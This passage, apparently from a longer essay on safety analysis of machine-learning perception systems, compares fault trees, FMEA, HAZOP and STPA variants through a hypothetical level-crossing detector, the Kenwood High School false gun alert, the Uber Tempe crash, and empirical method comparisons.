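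  - the detector is weak on wheelchair users and one is on the crossing (deficiency).

The deficiency is a minimal cut set by itself. Adding a second camera would not change this if both cameras fed the same model, because the deficiency would appear in both branches. Adding a radar that alerts on any large object could help, since the radar doesn't depend on the labels. The minimal cut set would then combine the deficiency with a radar failure.

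Zeller tried the method on a small rover with ultrasonic sensors and a learned pedestrian detector, looking at collisions and unintended stops. He concluded that the method was feasible and could show where safeguards were missing, but he did not compare the results with those of another method. Siemens also planned to apply it to obstacle detection for driverless regional trains, in a €23 million project with 16 partners that was due to run from 2022 to 2024.

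The extension adds less than its name suggests, because the crossing's ordinary fault tree already handled fog. It joined "fog" and "track not confirmed in fog" with an AND gate, and these are effectively a triggering condition and an insufficiency. Zeller himself thinks it is sometimes better to show the two separately. The practical benefit is that the analyst has to ask about deficiencies in every part, not only when a condition like fog comes to mind.

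Even then, the analyst has to know the triggering condition, which may be the hardest part. Dario and colleagues observe that engineers cannot trace most faults to particular inputs, and that a model can fail on images much like those it trained on. They distinguish three kinds of automatic monitor, which look for conditions outside the intended use, inputs unlike the training data, and signs that the model is likely to be wrong. A wheelchair user on a clear day is within the intended use, and if the training images included unlabelled wheelchair users, the picture also resembles the training data, so the first two kinds would probably not flag it. The third kind might flag a problem, but if it was trained on the same labels, it would probably treat the empty result as correct.

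### Deviations in what the system perceives

Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, look for dangerous differences between what the system perceives and what is really there, so they don't have to decide whether the detector has failed. They adapt the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed to analyse flows through pipes. In a HAZOP, the analyst applies a list of guide words, such as "more" or "late", to each flow. Molloy and McDermid treat information as the flow.

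This table applies some of their guide words to the crossing's list of confirmed people:

| Guide word | Deviation at the crossing |
|---|---|
| No | The list is empty while someone is on the track |
| Less | The list shows one person where there are two |
| As well as | The list includes a shadow |
| Other than | The system takes a person for a vehicle |
| Late | The person appears after the train can no longer stop |
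| Intermittent | The person appears, disappears and appears again |

"Less" leads to a hazard that appears in neither the fault tree nor the STPA. If a child is standing behind a parent, the system may detect only the parent. This does no harm at first, because one person is enough for an alert. But when the parent steps off the track, the system reports that the person has left, and the alert ends while the child is still on the track. The requirement to distinguish "person left" from "track lost" would not help, because the tracked person did leave.

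Molloy and McDermid added "intermittent" to the traditional guide words because of how perception fails in practice. One of their examples is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Its software repeatedly reclassified her, discarding the record of her earlier movements each time, and identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact.

They consider STPA useful for a whole vehicle but think a model of information flow suits sensing better. The STPA of the crossing supports this view, since it got to the case of an undetected person only in its fourth step, whereas the guide word "no" leads to that case immediately.

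Some of the guide words overlap, and Molloy and McDermid say that experience may show which ones to merge. The number of combinations to examine can also grow quickly. They stress that not every deviation is dangerous, so the analyst still needs to understand the rest of the system. They illustrate the method with a partial analysis of lane keeping and distance control. The method would record a missed wheelchair user as another case of "no". It has a column for causes, but no guide word that points to the labels.

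### Control loops around training

An analyst using STPA would ask who decides what the annotators mark, and how that person would find out that the decision was wrong. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, found that few analysts had asked this kind of question. Their search returned 144 papers, of which they kept 31 that applied STPA to learning-enabled systems. Only 2 of the 31 modelled the system's development as well as its operation, and none examined the inside of a learned model.

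The survey shows what analysts usually did with STPA, which is narrower than what the method allows. Analysts can already include developers, just as the crossing's control structure included the model team.

Qi and colleagues propose an extension called DeepSTPA, which makes development a standard part of the analysis. It adds control loops for data preparation, training and evaluation, with developers as controllers. They demonstrate it on a car's automatic emergency braking, using a model that learns by trial and error. One unsafe control action they identify is providing an incomplete reward function. The reward function scores the model's behaviour during training, so if a developer leaves out a secondary goal, the system may ignore it.

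For the crossing, the same approach could give this unsafe control action: the model team issues labelling instructions that leave out people in wheelchairs, for a detector that the railway will use at a crossing open to them. In one loss scenario, an annotator sees a wheelchair user, finds no rule for this case and has nobody to ask, and so leaves the person unmarked. The team tests the detector on images labelled under the same instructions, gets a low miss rate, and believes the detector works for everyone.

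Several requirements follow from the scenario:

- Annotators must be able to report people whom the instructions don't cover, and the team must answer before it trains the model.
- The railway must tell the team who uses the crossing.
- The team must measure misses separately for each of those groups, using labels made from separate instructions.

The ML FMEA row also led to separate instructions and a separate miss rate. The scenario adds the annotator's unanswered question and the railway's knowledge of its own users, while the row adds a severity score and a person responsible for the fix. A careful team could probably get all of this from either method, but the two methods use different prompts.

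Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA, based on a table of six attributes that they scored themselves. They rated STPA as identifying hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA as doing so "comprehensively", but also indicated that DeepSTPA costs more and is harder to use. They took the STPA baseline from another team's analysis of a basic emergency braking system, but applied DeepSTPA to a learned one. They call the result unsurprising, because a diagram with more control actions produces more unsafe control actions. The table therefore shows that DeepSTPA is broader, but not that it finds important hazards that a competent STPA of the same system would miss.

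### Is a layer a controller?

DeepSTPA also analyzes the layers of the neural network, which departs further from STPA. A convolutional layer moves a small window across the image to pick out features. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is how far it moves each time. Qi and colleagues list an unsafe control action in which "the kernel size or stride is too large" and the layer therefore extracts too little information.

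DeepSTPA's entry for a layer that loses information is not an unsafe control action under STPA's rules, because a layer does not control its own kernel size and has no process model that feedback could correct. The entry would fit easily into an FMEA, with the layer as the part, lost information as the failure mode and the large stride as the cause. At the level of layers, DeepSTPA therefore looks like component analysis.

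Developers choose the kernel size, and their choice is a command. The entry therefore becomes proper STPA once the analyst rewrites it to include the choice and who makes it: the model team chooses a large stride when people at the far side of the crossing are only a few pixels tall. This version also shows when the stride is dangerous and who can change it. An entry that leaves out the team loses most of what STPA would have contributed.

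Looking inside the model may still help its developers. But the requirements Qi and colleagues derive at this level, such as varying the training data and replaying past experience, are common practices that a developer might adopt without any hazard analysis. Fault tree analysts learned to stop dividing a system where they no longer had good failure data, and it seems sensible to do the same here.

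*RL-STPA*, a 2026 extension for models that learn by trial and error, instead handles the opaque model by dividing its task into phases and testing the trained model in each one. In its example, a drone delivers a package in a forest, and the phases are flying towards the target, avoiding obstacles and landing. The analyst looks for conditions that lead to unsafe behaviour by adding sensor noise or wind, blocking up to half of the field of view, or delaying the data by up to five frames. The analyst then uses the results to decide how to change the training.

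This approach looks for loss scenarios by running experiments instead of studying the control structure, so it too moves towards testing a component. Its developers say it can't give formal guarantees. At the crossing, an engineer could use similar tests to learn how much of a person a van can hide before the tracker loses them. The tests would reveal the problem with wheelchair users only if they included wheelchair users.

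### When every training step works

An analyst can use process FMEA to trace a mistake from one training step to the next. In the wheelchair row, bad labels also distort the false alert count, so the team may later raise the threshold to suppress apparent false alerts, some of which are correct detections. The analyst can record this in the effect column. Process FMEA is harder to apply when no step contains a mistake.

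Suppose a standing adult at the far side of the crossing is 40 pixels tall in the original images, and a wheelchair user is 31. When the team combines these images with those from other cameras, it halves their size to match. The adult is now 20 pixels tall and the wheelchair user 15.5. An automatic check then discards every label less than 16 pixels tall, because boxes that small are usually errors. Both steps are reasonable, but together they remove the far-side wheelchair users from the training labels and keep the standing adults.

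The ML FMEA template has an entry for incorrect scaling, but the scaling here is correct. Each row starts with something wrong in one step, so an analyst could approve both steps and miss the combination. A column for conditions in earlier steps would help, like the column for upstream parts in fault hazard analysis.

The combination fits naturally into STPA, because an unsafe control action includes its context. Here, the team discards labels less than 16 pixels tall when someone has already halved the images. The analyst may still not think of it. In Qi and colleagues' published example, the developers' unsafe actions are "incomplete reward function design" and "wrong hyperparameter setting", and neither includes the state of another step. With either method, the team could catch the problem by counting the labelled wheelchair users before and after each step.

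## Can component analysis capture hazards between model, operator and organisation?

Counting labels can catch a mistake in the training process, but a change to the detector can do harm outside that process even when the change works as the model team hoped.

Suppose 10,000 trains pass the level crossing, and a person is on the track for 10 of them. The system raises an alert for 99% of those people, and a false alert for 2% of trains when the track is clear. The model team then lowers the confidence threshold. The figures below are invented, including how often the dispatcher responds, and assume that every stop order arrives in time.

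| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People who trigger an alert | 99% | 99.9% |
| Clear-track trains with a false alert | 2% | 10% |
| Real alerts | 9.9 | 9.99 |
| False alerts | 199.8 | 999 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| Real alerts that the dispatcher acts on | 95% | 80% |
| People for whom the train stops | 94.1% | 79.9% |

The model team has reduced the share of people the model misses from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and could fairly report a tenfold improvement. But the dispatcher used to see about 20 false alerts for each real one and now sees 100. If the dispatcher's response falls as shown, trains stop for 14 fewer people in every 100 than before.

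A much smaller fall in the dispatcher's response rate, of less than one percentage point, would also cancel the gain. If the dispatcher still acted on 95% of real alerts, the new threshold would raise successful stops only from 94.05% to 94.9%, because the old detector missed only 1 person in 100. The break-even response rate is 0.9405 / 0.999 = 94.1%.

As in the earlier example of a lowered threshold, the crossing's fault tree gives the right answer once the analyst has the response rate, but that rate is hard to measure. To measure a rate near 95% to within one percentage point, the railway would need about 1,800 real alerts, and the crossing produces about 10 for every 10,000 trains. The railway would have to wait for 1.8 million trains, or stage alerts and assume that dispatchers respond to drills as they would to real alerts.

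### How people respond to false alerts

Laboratory evidence supports the direction of the change, though not its size. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had volunteers respond to alarms while working on another task. About 90% of the volunteers roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. A dispatcher who did the same would act on about 5% of alerts at the original threshold and 1% at the lower one, which would make the system nearly useless. Dispatchers would probably do much better, because they can check a picture and they know that someone may die, but the railway would need to run its own trials to find out how much better.

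Frequent alerts can weaken the response in real emergencies too. *Uvalde school's alert system hampered by poor Wi-Fi and desensitized staff* (Bruggeman, 2022) describes an investigation of the shooting at Robb Elementary School in Texas, where a gunman killed 21 people. Three months before the shooting, the school district had introduced a digital alert system to tell staff about police activity at or near its schools. The investigators found that frequent notifications had desensitised staff and that poor Wi-Fi had made the system less effective. The case does not show how much each cause contributed, and the alerts did not come from a learned detector.

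Real detection systems can have base rates as bad as the invented ones. In Baltimore's city schools, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, Evolv's entrance scanners check 14,000 entries each morning, and roughly 30% trigger an alert. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, nearly all for things like laptops and drink containers. The scanners detected no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in the next. School officials think the scanners deter people from bringing weapons, which may be true, but with so few weapons found, the staff who check bags have almost no experience of a correct alert.

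Ignoring the system is only one possible reaction. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, consider an air traffic controller whose AI assistant keeps giving recommendations that the controller cannot understand. The controller may stop consulting it, which they call disuse, or follow it without understanding it, which they call misuse. Their system is invented, so this is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it is a reason not to assume that operators who see many false alerts will always err by doing too little.

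### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, had a bag of crisps when police officers with drawn guns handcuffed and searched him on 20 October 2025.

The county's schools use software from the company Omnilert to search camera images for guns. The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* quotes a company spokesperson who said that Omnilert's monitoring team had looked at the image, judged that it closely resembled a gun, and forwarded it to the schools. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains what should happen next. Trained safety staff validate or cancel the alert, and they notify the police only if they validate it. Other staff receive alerts and cancellations just to keep them informed. The same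 statement gives this timeline:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issues the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: Two safety officials and a member of the police department review the alert and cancel it.
- 7:17 p.m.: The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours.
- 7:23 p.m.: The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

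The reviewers cancelled the alert within about two minutes, some 17 minutes before police arrived, according to the school system's timeline, Omnilert and the students' lawsuit. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* instead places the cancellation after police had found no weapon, which would make this a case of slow review.

According to the Baltimore Banner, Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip. Fifteen people received the notification, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal opened it as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to zoom in. The inspector general noted that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the cancellation message. Investigators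 heard that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but could not verify this because they received no attendance logs.

Allen and three friends sued in November 2026. No court has ruled on their claims, some of which go further than the inspector general's report or conflict with it:

| Question | Inspector general's report | Lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| What set off the alert? | The position and angle of the student's hand | A bag of crisps, with a 90% confidence rating |
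| Did the principal know that staff had cancelled it? | Not until police had cleared the grounds, by the principal's own account | The principal overrode the cancellation |
| How often are alerts wrong? | Fewer than 1% required a call to the police | More than 99% were false positives |

IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports the confidence rating given in the complaint, and WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* reports the override claim. The two columns differ on what the principal knew, which matters for prevention because a clearer cancellation message would help someone who missed it but would not stop someone who had read it and called the police anyway.

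WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* attributes the 99% figure to the lawsuit's account of the inspector general's report. The two statements in the last row are not equivalent, because the software might find something gun-shaped, such as a realistic toy or a police officer's own gun, that does not require a call to the police.

The students' lawyer also says the county gets 12 false positives a day. Across the 9,500 cameras in the inspector general's report, that would be one false alert per camera about every two years. Someone testing a single camera would hardly see any, while staff reviewing alerts for the whole county would see several on most days.

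The inspector general found no bias in the software because, according to The Baltimore Banner, it analyses a moving object without taking race or gender into account. That isn't conclusive, because a detector that takes no account of a group can still make more mistakes about it, as the crossing's detector did with wheelchair users. Comparing false alert rates between groups would provide stronger evidence. Findings about the software also can't settle Allen's grandfather's question of whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

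### Two diagrams of the same evening

An analyst could draw this fault tree for the event:

- Armed officers confront a student who has no gun, because
  - an alert about a harmless object goes out, because
    - the detector flags the object, AND
    - Omnilert's team approves the image, AND
  - officers respond to the alert, because
    - the school system's reviewers validate it, OR
    - somebody else reports it, AND the cancellation does not reach the officers.

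The tree has two minimal cut sets. In the smaller one, the detector and both groups of reviewers make a mistake. Kenwood matches the larger one, in which the school system's reviewers decide correctly. An analyst who started with the smallest cut sets, as fault tree analysts usually do, would first have considered improving the school system's review, which had worked at Kenwood.

The tree can also show why the number of recipients matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that the reviewers correctly cancel 3,000 false alerts and each of 15 recipients has a 1 in 50,000 chance of reporting a given cancelled alert to the police. The expected number of mistaken reports is 3,000 × 15 / 50,000 = 0.9. With 5 recipients it would be 0.3. This supports the inspector general's recommendation to review how many people get the alerts. It also shows that a system with thousands of false alerts can produce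 an incident like this one even if each recipient almost never makes the mistake.

A control structure puts the same people in a different arrangement:

| Controller | What it can do | What it had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| School system's management | Set procedures, training and the list of recipients | Reviews of past incidents |
| Omnilert's monitoring team | Forward the image or reject it | The image |
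| School safety staff | Validate or cancel the alert, and notify police if it is valid | The image, a short video and the camera's location |
| Principal | Report a danger to the resource officer | The alert, the video and a cancellation message the principal says went unnoticed |
| Resource officer | Call the precinct | The principal's report |
| Precinct | Send officers | The resource officer's call |

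Here the analyst can see two routes to the police, but only one goes through the people who can cancel an alert. Cancelling changes the alert's status but gives the precinct no instruction. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's related finding that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

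The diagram also leads the analyst to ask what each message contained. Omnilert forwarded an image of what appeared to be a firearm. The responding officers received a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, with no mention of the review. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes the students' account, in which the officers had not seen the cancellation. The lawsuit also claims that the officers had Allen's picture and did not examine it before drawing their guns.

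One unsafe control action follows from the table: the principal reports an alert to the police after safety staff have cancelled it. The obvious requirement is for the precinct to check the alert's status with safety staff while officers are on their way. The inspector general recommended that everyone use Omnilert's app, so that they see alerts in the same format, and that the schools and the police train together twice a year. Those measures should make the principal's mistake less likely, but they would do less to help the officers if someone made it anyway.

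Both diagrams therefore include the cancellation that failed to reach the officers. The fault tree is better for working out how much it would help to have fewer recipients. The control structure gives a clearer reason to look at the precinct, which received no information about whether staff had reviewed the alert.

Decisions at higher levels of control can make the detection chain less safe. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) describes a two-year study of ways to detect deadly weapons in public schools and rapidly report them to law enforcement. Rapid reporting could save lives in a shooting, but a faster report at Kenwood would have left less time to notice the cancellation. A study that also covered how schools can withdraw a report would address both dangers.

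Reducing missed detections can also add false alerts. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student and then himself. The school had Omnilert's gun detection software, but the gun was not in view of the cameras running it, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*. Omnilert has since recommended that schools run gun detection on all eligible cameras where they can. This should find more guns, but it will probably also send more false alerts to the same reviewers, which a fault tree for missed guns would not show.

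### The crash in Tempe

The second case is the Uber test car whose unstable perception Molloy and McDermid used as an example. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car that hit her first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software changed her classification several times, among vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Molloy and McDermid say that the software classified her as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, but the NTSB found that it never did. At 1.2 seconds, it again classified her as a bicycle, now in the car's path.

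A woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her classification, so it treated her as standing still or as travelling along the next lane. When it predicted a collision, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily.

The design relied on the operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. The operator had been looking at a phone streaming a television show, and braked only after the collision. The car had the manufacturer's emergency braking, but this was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

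A fault tree for a high-speed impact could have a single AND gate with five events below it:

- The software keeps changing Herzberg's classification.
- Each change discards her earlier positions.
- The software holds back braking for one second.
- The manufacturer's emergency braking is off.
- The operator does not brake in time.

The one-second delay belongs on the list, although braking immediately would probably not have prevented the collision. The car was travelling at about 19 m/s when the software predicted the collision. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the speed at which it hit Herzberg from about 17 m/s to roughly 7 m/s.

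A cut set of five events looks safer than it is when some of the events are certain. Uber had made three of the five permanent features of the car, so their probability was 1, and only the unstable classification and the inattentive operator could vary. If those two were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance, all five events would coincide once in 10,000 occasions. If all five were independent and had that chance, they would coincide once in 10 billion. An analyst reading the tree carefully would notice the difference, but it is easy to overlook in a diagram with five separate boxes.

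The control structure adds the reasons why the operator might not be watching:

| Controller | What it can do | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Set conditions for testing automated cars | Companies to manage the risk |
| Uber's managers | Decide staffing, rules for operators and software releases | Operators to follow the rules, and recordings that managers seldom reviewed |
| Operator | Take over and brake | Watching the road, and a warning that sounded 0.2 seconds before impact |
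| Driving software | Brake and steer | Its prediction of Herzberg's path, and the operator as a backup |

About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the crew from two operators to one. This staffing change also removed a possible check on the person whose attention the software depended on. Cameras in the car recorded the operator, so managers could have found out that operators were looking at phones, but they rarely reviewed the recordings.

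The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Official investigators can thus name an individual's omission as the main cause and still recognise that the organisation made it more likely.

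### Writing the links as conditional events

A defender of component analysis can accept all of this and still object that none of it needs STPA, because a fault tree can include any link between parts as a conditional event, as it did with fog at the level crossing. For the threshold change, the analyst replaces "dispatcher does not respond" with "dispatcher does not respond when 99% of alerts are false". For Tempe, the event becomes "operator does not brake when alone and seldom checked".

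Conditional events let the analyst calculate the effect of an organisational decision, such as cutting the number of operators from two to one. Suppose a lone operator is looking away on 10% of the occasions that matter. If two operators looked away independently, both would be looking away on 1% of them, so removing one would make it ten times more likely that nobody was watching. The operators probably wouldn't be independent, since each might relax because the other was there, but the analyst can include this dependence in the calculation if someone can measure it.

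Catalogues of failure modes can help analysts find these conditions. In the one that Larwood and colleagues propose, the analyst first draws the activities of the person and the machine side by side. At every point where information passes between them, the analyst applies a set of questions about the machine's output and the person's intentions, adapts the answers to the system, and traces causes and effects through the diagram. This table applies some of the questions to the dispatcher's alerts:

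| Topic in the catalogue | Possible problem at the crossing |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Almost every alert is false |
| Bias | False alerts cluster around sunset, when shadows are long |
| Stability | An alert flickers because the score keeps crossing the threshold |
| Uncertainty | The screen does not show how confident the detector is |
| Robustness | The detector gets worse in fog without any warning |
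| Disuse | The dispatcher stops checking alerts |
| Misuse | The dispatcher takes an empty list as proof that the track is clear |

An analyst who listed "almost every alert is false" as a failure mode and traced its effects could well arrive at "the dispatcher stops checking alerts", which is the hazard in the threshold example. Component methods can therefore represent this kind of hazard.

The catalogue covers less of the Kenwood case. Its questions would apply to the cancellation message, which reached the principal in an easily overlooked form. But the principal's report to the resource officer passed between two people, and Larwood and colleagues focus on problems specific to autonomous systems, leaving the rest to established human factors and safety methods. They also say that the catalogue is not exhaustive and that they offer no fixed method for tracing effects. An analyst would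 need another method to find a staffing decision like Uber's.

Another component-level strategy is to design the system so that safety depends less on the links between model, operator and organisation. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) propose software that forecasts how hydrogen will spread if it leaks while a ship is refuelling. Operators can use the forecast to act early. If the gas reaches a flammable concentration, a separate conventional controller automatically stops the refuelling. Flehmig and colleagues argue that faults in the parts that check the AI's inputs and behaviour may trigger unnecessary action but do not compromise safety.

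The argument holds for that shutdown as long as the controller and its sensors are independent, because operators who no longer trust the forecasts cannot weaken the shutdown by ignoring them. They might still miss chances to act early, so the shutdown would have to work more often. The argument doesn't hold for the level crossing, where the automatic stop order relies on the same detector as the dispatcher. It applies even less to Kenwood, where the unnecessary action was itself the danger.

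### Would anyone have written it down beforehand?

It's easy to find the right box for an event that has already happened. All four diagrams of Kenwood and Tempe above were drawn after the events, so they cannot show that either method would have predicted them. A fairer comparison is to ask which rules or prompts would have led an analyst to each event, using only information available at the time.

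At Kenwood, a fault tree analyst would first have had to choose the right top event. In its statement about the lawsuit, Omnilert called missing a real gun the worst possible outcome. An analyst who agreed might have drawn a tree for missed guns and never considered a student held at gunpoint. An analyst using STPA could have made the same choice, but STPA's guidance to state losses broadly makes that less likely. For example, the loss "someone at the school dies or is injured" includes a student whom the police shoot by mistake.

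Even with the right top event, the handbook's ground rules for fault trees would have discouraged analysts from including the principal. The rules advise leaving out unforeseen wrong actions, and the principal's report of an alert that staff had already cancelled was one. In STPA, analysts examine when a controller would cause harm by giving each command, which prompts them to look for this kind of mistake.

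That prompt helps only if the principal's report appears in the control structure, and the official procedure gave an analyst little reason to include it. Under that procedure, principals received the alerts for information and safety staff called the police. Even after the event, according to The Baltimore Banner, the school system's spokesperson first said the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, then clarified that administrators were expected to contact central security staff. If the school system was unsure who should do what, an analyst working from its documents could easily have drawn the wrong structure.

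An analyst who compared each controller's feedback with its responsibilities, as STPA recommends, might have questioned the list of recipients, because the principal was receiving pictures of possible gunmen but had no assigned decision to make about them. The analyst should then have asked what a principal would do with such a picture. This is the best reason to think STPA could have found the Kenwood scenario in advance, although it would have been one entry in a long list, and the team would have had to investigate it before running out of time.

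The Tempe crash is weaker evidence for STPA. The software's designers knew that they had delayed braking and were relying on the operator. Fault tree analysts routinely include omissions such as an operator failing to brake, and applying the guide word "late" to braking would also have identified the one-second delay. The NTSB found that Uber's risk assessment was inadequate and that the company had no safety plan for its testing division, so the crash is poor evidence that competent component analysis fails. STPA would more likely have helped by leading analysts to examine the decision to remove the second operator, because it treats staffing as a command that can be unsafe in a given context. A component analyst could also have examined that decision, but only after recognising that it changed the probability of an event in the braking software's fault tree.

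To prepare for a threshold change at the level crossing, either kind of analyst could ask dispatchers what they do after the twentieth false alert. At Kenwood, the equivalent was to ask a principal what they would do if they received a picture of a student with a gun on their phone at seven in the evening, and whether they would look for a second message before calling the police.

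## Do the methods find different hazards in practice?

Any analysis of Kenwood or Tempe is subject to hindsight. One way to avoid this is to have people analyse the same system with different methods and compare their findings. Researchers have done this several times, mostly on systems without a learned model.

### One car system, two analysts

Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on the car system from the earlier FMEA example. The system warns the driver about obstacles and brakes if the driver doesn't react.

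Sulaman carried out the STPA first and judged in *Hazard Analysis Using STPA* (2014) that the method took moderate effort. Armin Beer, a consultant with about 25 years in software testing, later carried out the FMEA from the same documents without looking at the STPA results. No list of correct answers existed for either analysis.

The FMEA identified 21 hazards and the STPA 22. Sulaman and colleagues counted 13 in common and 30 distinct hazards. They called the results similar but concluded that the methods complemented each other, since neither found every hazard.

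The figure of 13 is slightly misleading. Two of the STPA entries were broad enough to match two FMEA entries each, so the 13 matching FMEA entries correspond to only 11 STPA entries. That leaves 11 entries that only STPA found, although the paper gives 9. The published percentages for each type of error also fit 11, and converting them back into counts gives this table:

| Type of error | Only STPA (11 entries) | Only FMEA (8 entries) | Both (11 entries) |
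|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between components | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Software | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Component failure | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Human | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole system | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An entry can count under several types. The table doesn't support the claim that FMEA cannot identify software errors, a claim Sulaman and colleagues found in earlier papers on STPA. The table slightly supports the claim that STPA is better at finding interactions, but the difference is two entries.

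The totals also depend on how the researchers matched the lists, and other reasonable choices could have produced a different overlap. They treated "erroneous radar and camera" in the FMEA and incorrect input from the object detection system in the STPA as different hazards, although the STPA entry gives malfunctioning radar and cameras as a cause. They matched a missing braking signal with frequent restarts of the whole system, but found no match for the FMEA entry "activation of auto brake fails".

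A bigger problem is that the lists contain different kinds of entries. An FMEA entry is a way one part can go wrong, while an STPA entry here is the result of a missing, wrong or late signal. Neither is a hazard as Leveson and Thomas define it. Under their definition, most of the 30 entries can lead to one of two hazards: the car does not brake for an obstacle, or it brakes unnecessarily. The two analysts largely agreed on those hazards but differed on the causes.

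Sulaman and colleagues thought STPA was better than FMEA at identifying causes. The STPA often listed a delayed message or a controller with an incomplete process model where the FMEA listed only "software defect". The more detailed causes would be more useful to a railway, which can't fix a "software defect" without knowing what the software does wrong. But much of the extra detail is repetition, since the STPA lists missing and delayed communication under most of its entries.

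Neither analyst found any human errors, so an analyst can evidently carry out an STPA and still overlook the operator. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input, but it warns a driver, who can stop heeding warnings just as the dispatcher at the level crossing can. The STPA analyst rated a missing warning as negligible because the automatic brakes should prevent the collision. Leveson and Thomas later told analysts to avoid this kind of reliance on a safeguard.

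The study also provides little evidence about learned detectors. Sulaman and colleagues noted that object detection could be simple or very complex, and chose the simple version. They listed faulty devices, software defects and communication errors as causes of wrong detections, but did not mention fog, unusual obstacles or training data. In the FMEA, "erroneous radar and camera" got a risk priority number of 18, tied for second lowest among the 21 entries. A team analysing the level crossing would probably rank the detector much higher.

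### Students with two hours

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA using 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, whom they randomly divided into three groups of seven. Most were master's students, and they rated their own safety analysis experience as low.

Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, and an aircraft collision warning system. For each method, the students had two hours of training and then two hours to write a joint list of software safety requirements. They did not know the researchers' hypotheses. These are the average results:

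| Measure | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA was significantly more effective than FMEA (p = 0.021) and fault trees (p = 0.001), but took significantly longer than either. The students rated the three methods about equally easy to understand and use, but considered STPA more applicable to software than FMEA.

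Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure recall, which normally means the share of existing items that were found. They had no list of the requirements that should exist, so they divided by the number that all three methods produced. The three averages add up to 100%, which suggests that they did not remove duplicates. If every group had written the same ten requirements, each method would have scored 33%, whether those ten were all that mattered or only a small part of it. The measure therefore shows which method led students to write the most requirements, but not which one missed the fewest.

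The experiment did not grade the requirements for correctness or importance, though a longer list may still be better. Fault trees were also at a disadvantage because each tree covers only one top event.

The second measure assesses variety, so it is harder to score well by repeating the same thing. However, the categories came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws and included missing feedback. STPA analysts routinely look for missing feedback, so the measure may favour their method. FMEA still came close, scoring 63% to STPA's 70%.

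The sample is smaller than 21 because each group handed in one report per task. The comparison of effectiveness uses nine reports, three for each method. Every group used every method, which helps to balance differences in ability, but one group that worked well with one method could still change the result considerably.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that fault trees and FMEA are more efficient than STPA, by which they mean quicker. But on the averages above, STPA produced about 10% more requirements per minute than FMEA and about 45% more than fault trees. The STPA groups used nearly all of their 120 minutes, so some may have stopped because time ran out.

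### Comparisons by STPA's developers

The results that most strongly favour STPA come from comparisons that Leveson co-wrote. In one of the two that Sulaman and colleagues describe, the researchers applied STPA to the H-II Transfer Vehicle, an unmanned Japanese spacecraft that supplied the International Space Station, and compared the results with the fault tree analysis used to certify it. They reported that STPA found every cause that the fault tree analysis had found, plus others involving software, system design and integration.

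The second covered a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans in places where the usual separation rules would stop them. The STPA produced 19 safety requirements that neither of the two official analysis documents contained.

A third, from 2014, compared STPA with ARP 4761, the earlier edition of the civil aircraft guidelines, using an aircraft wheel brake as the example. According to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, STPA identified hazards that the ARP 4761 process omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. The comparison also covered the methods' goals and their assumptions about how accidents happen.

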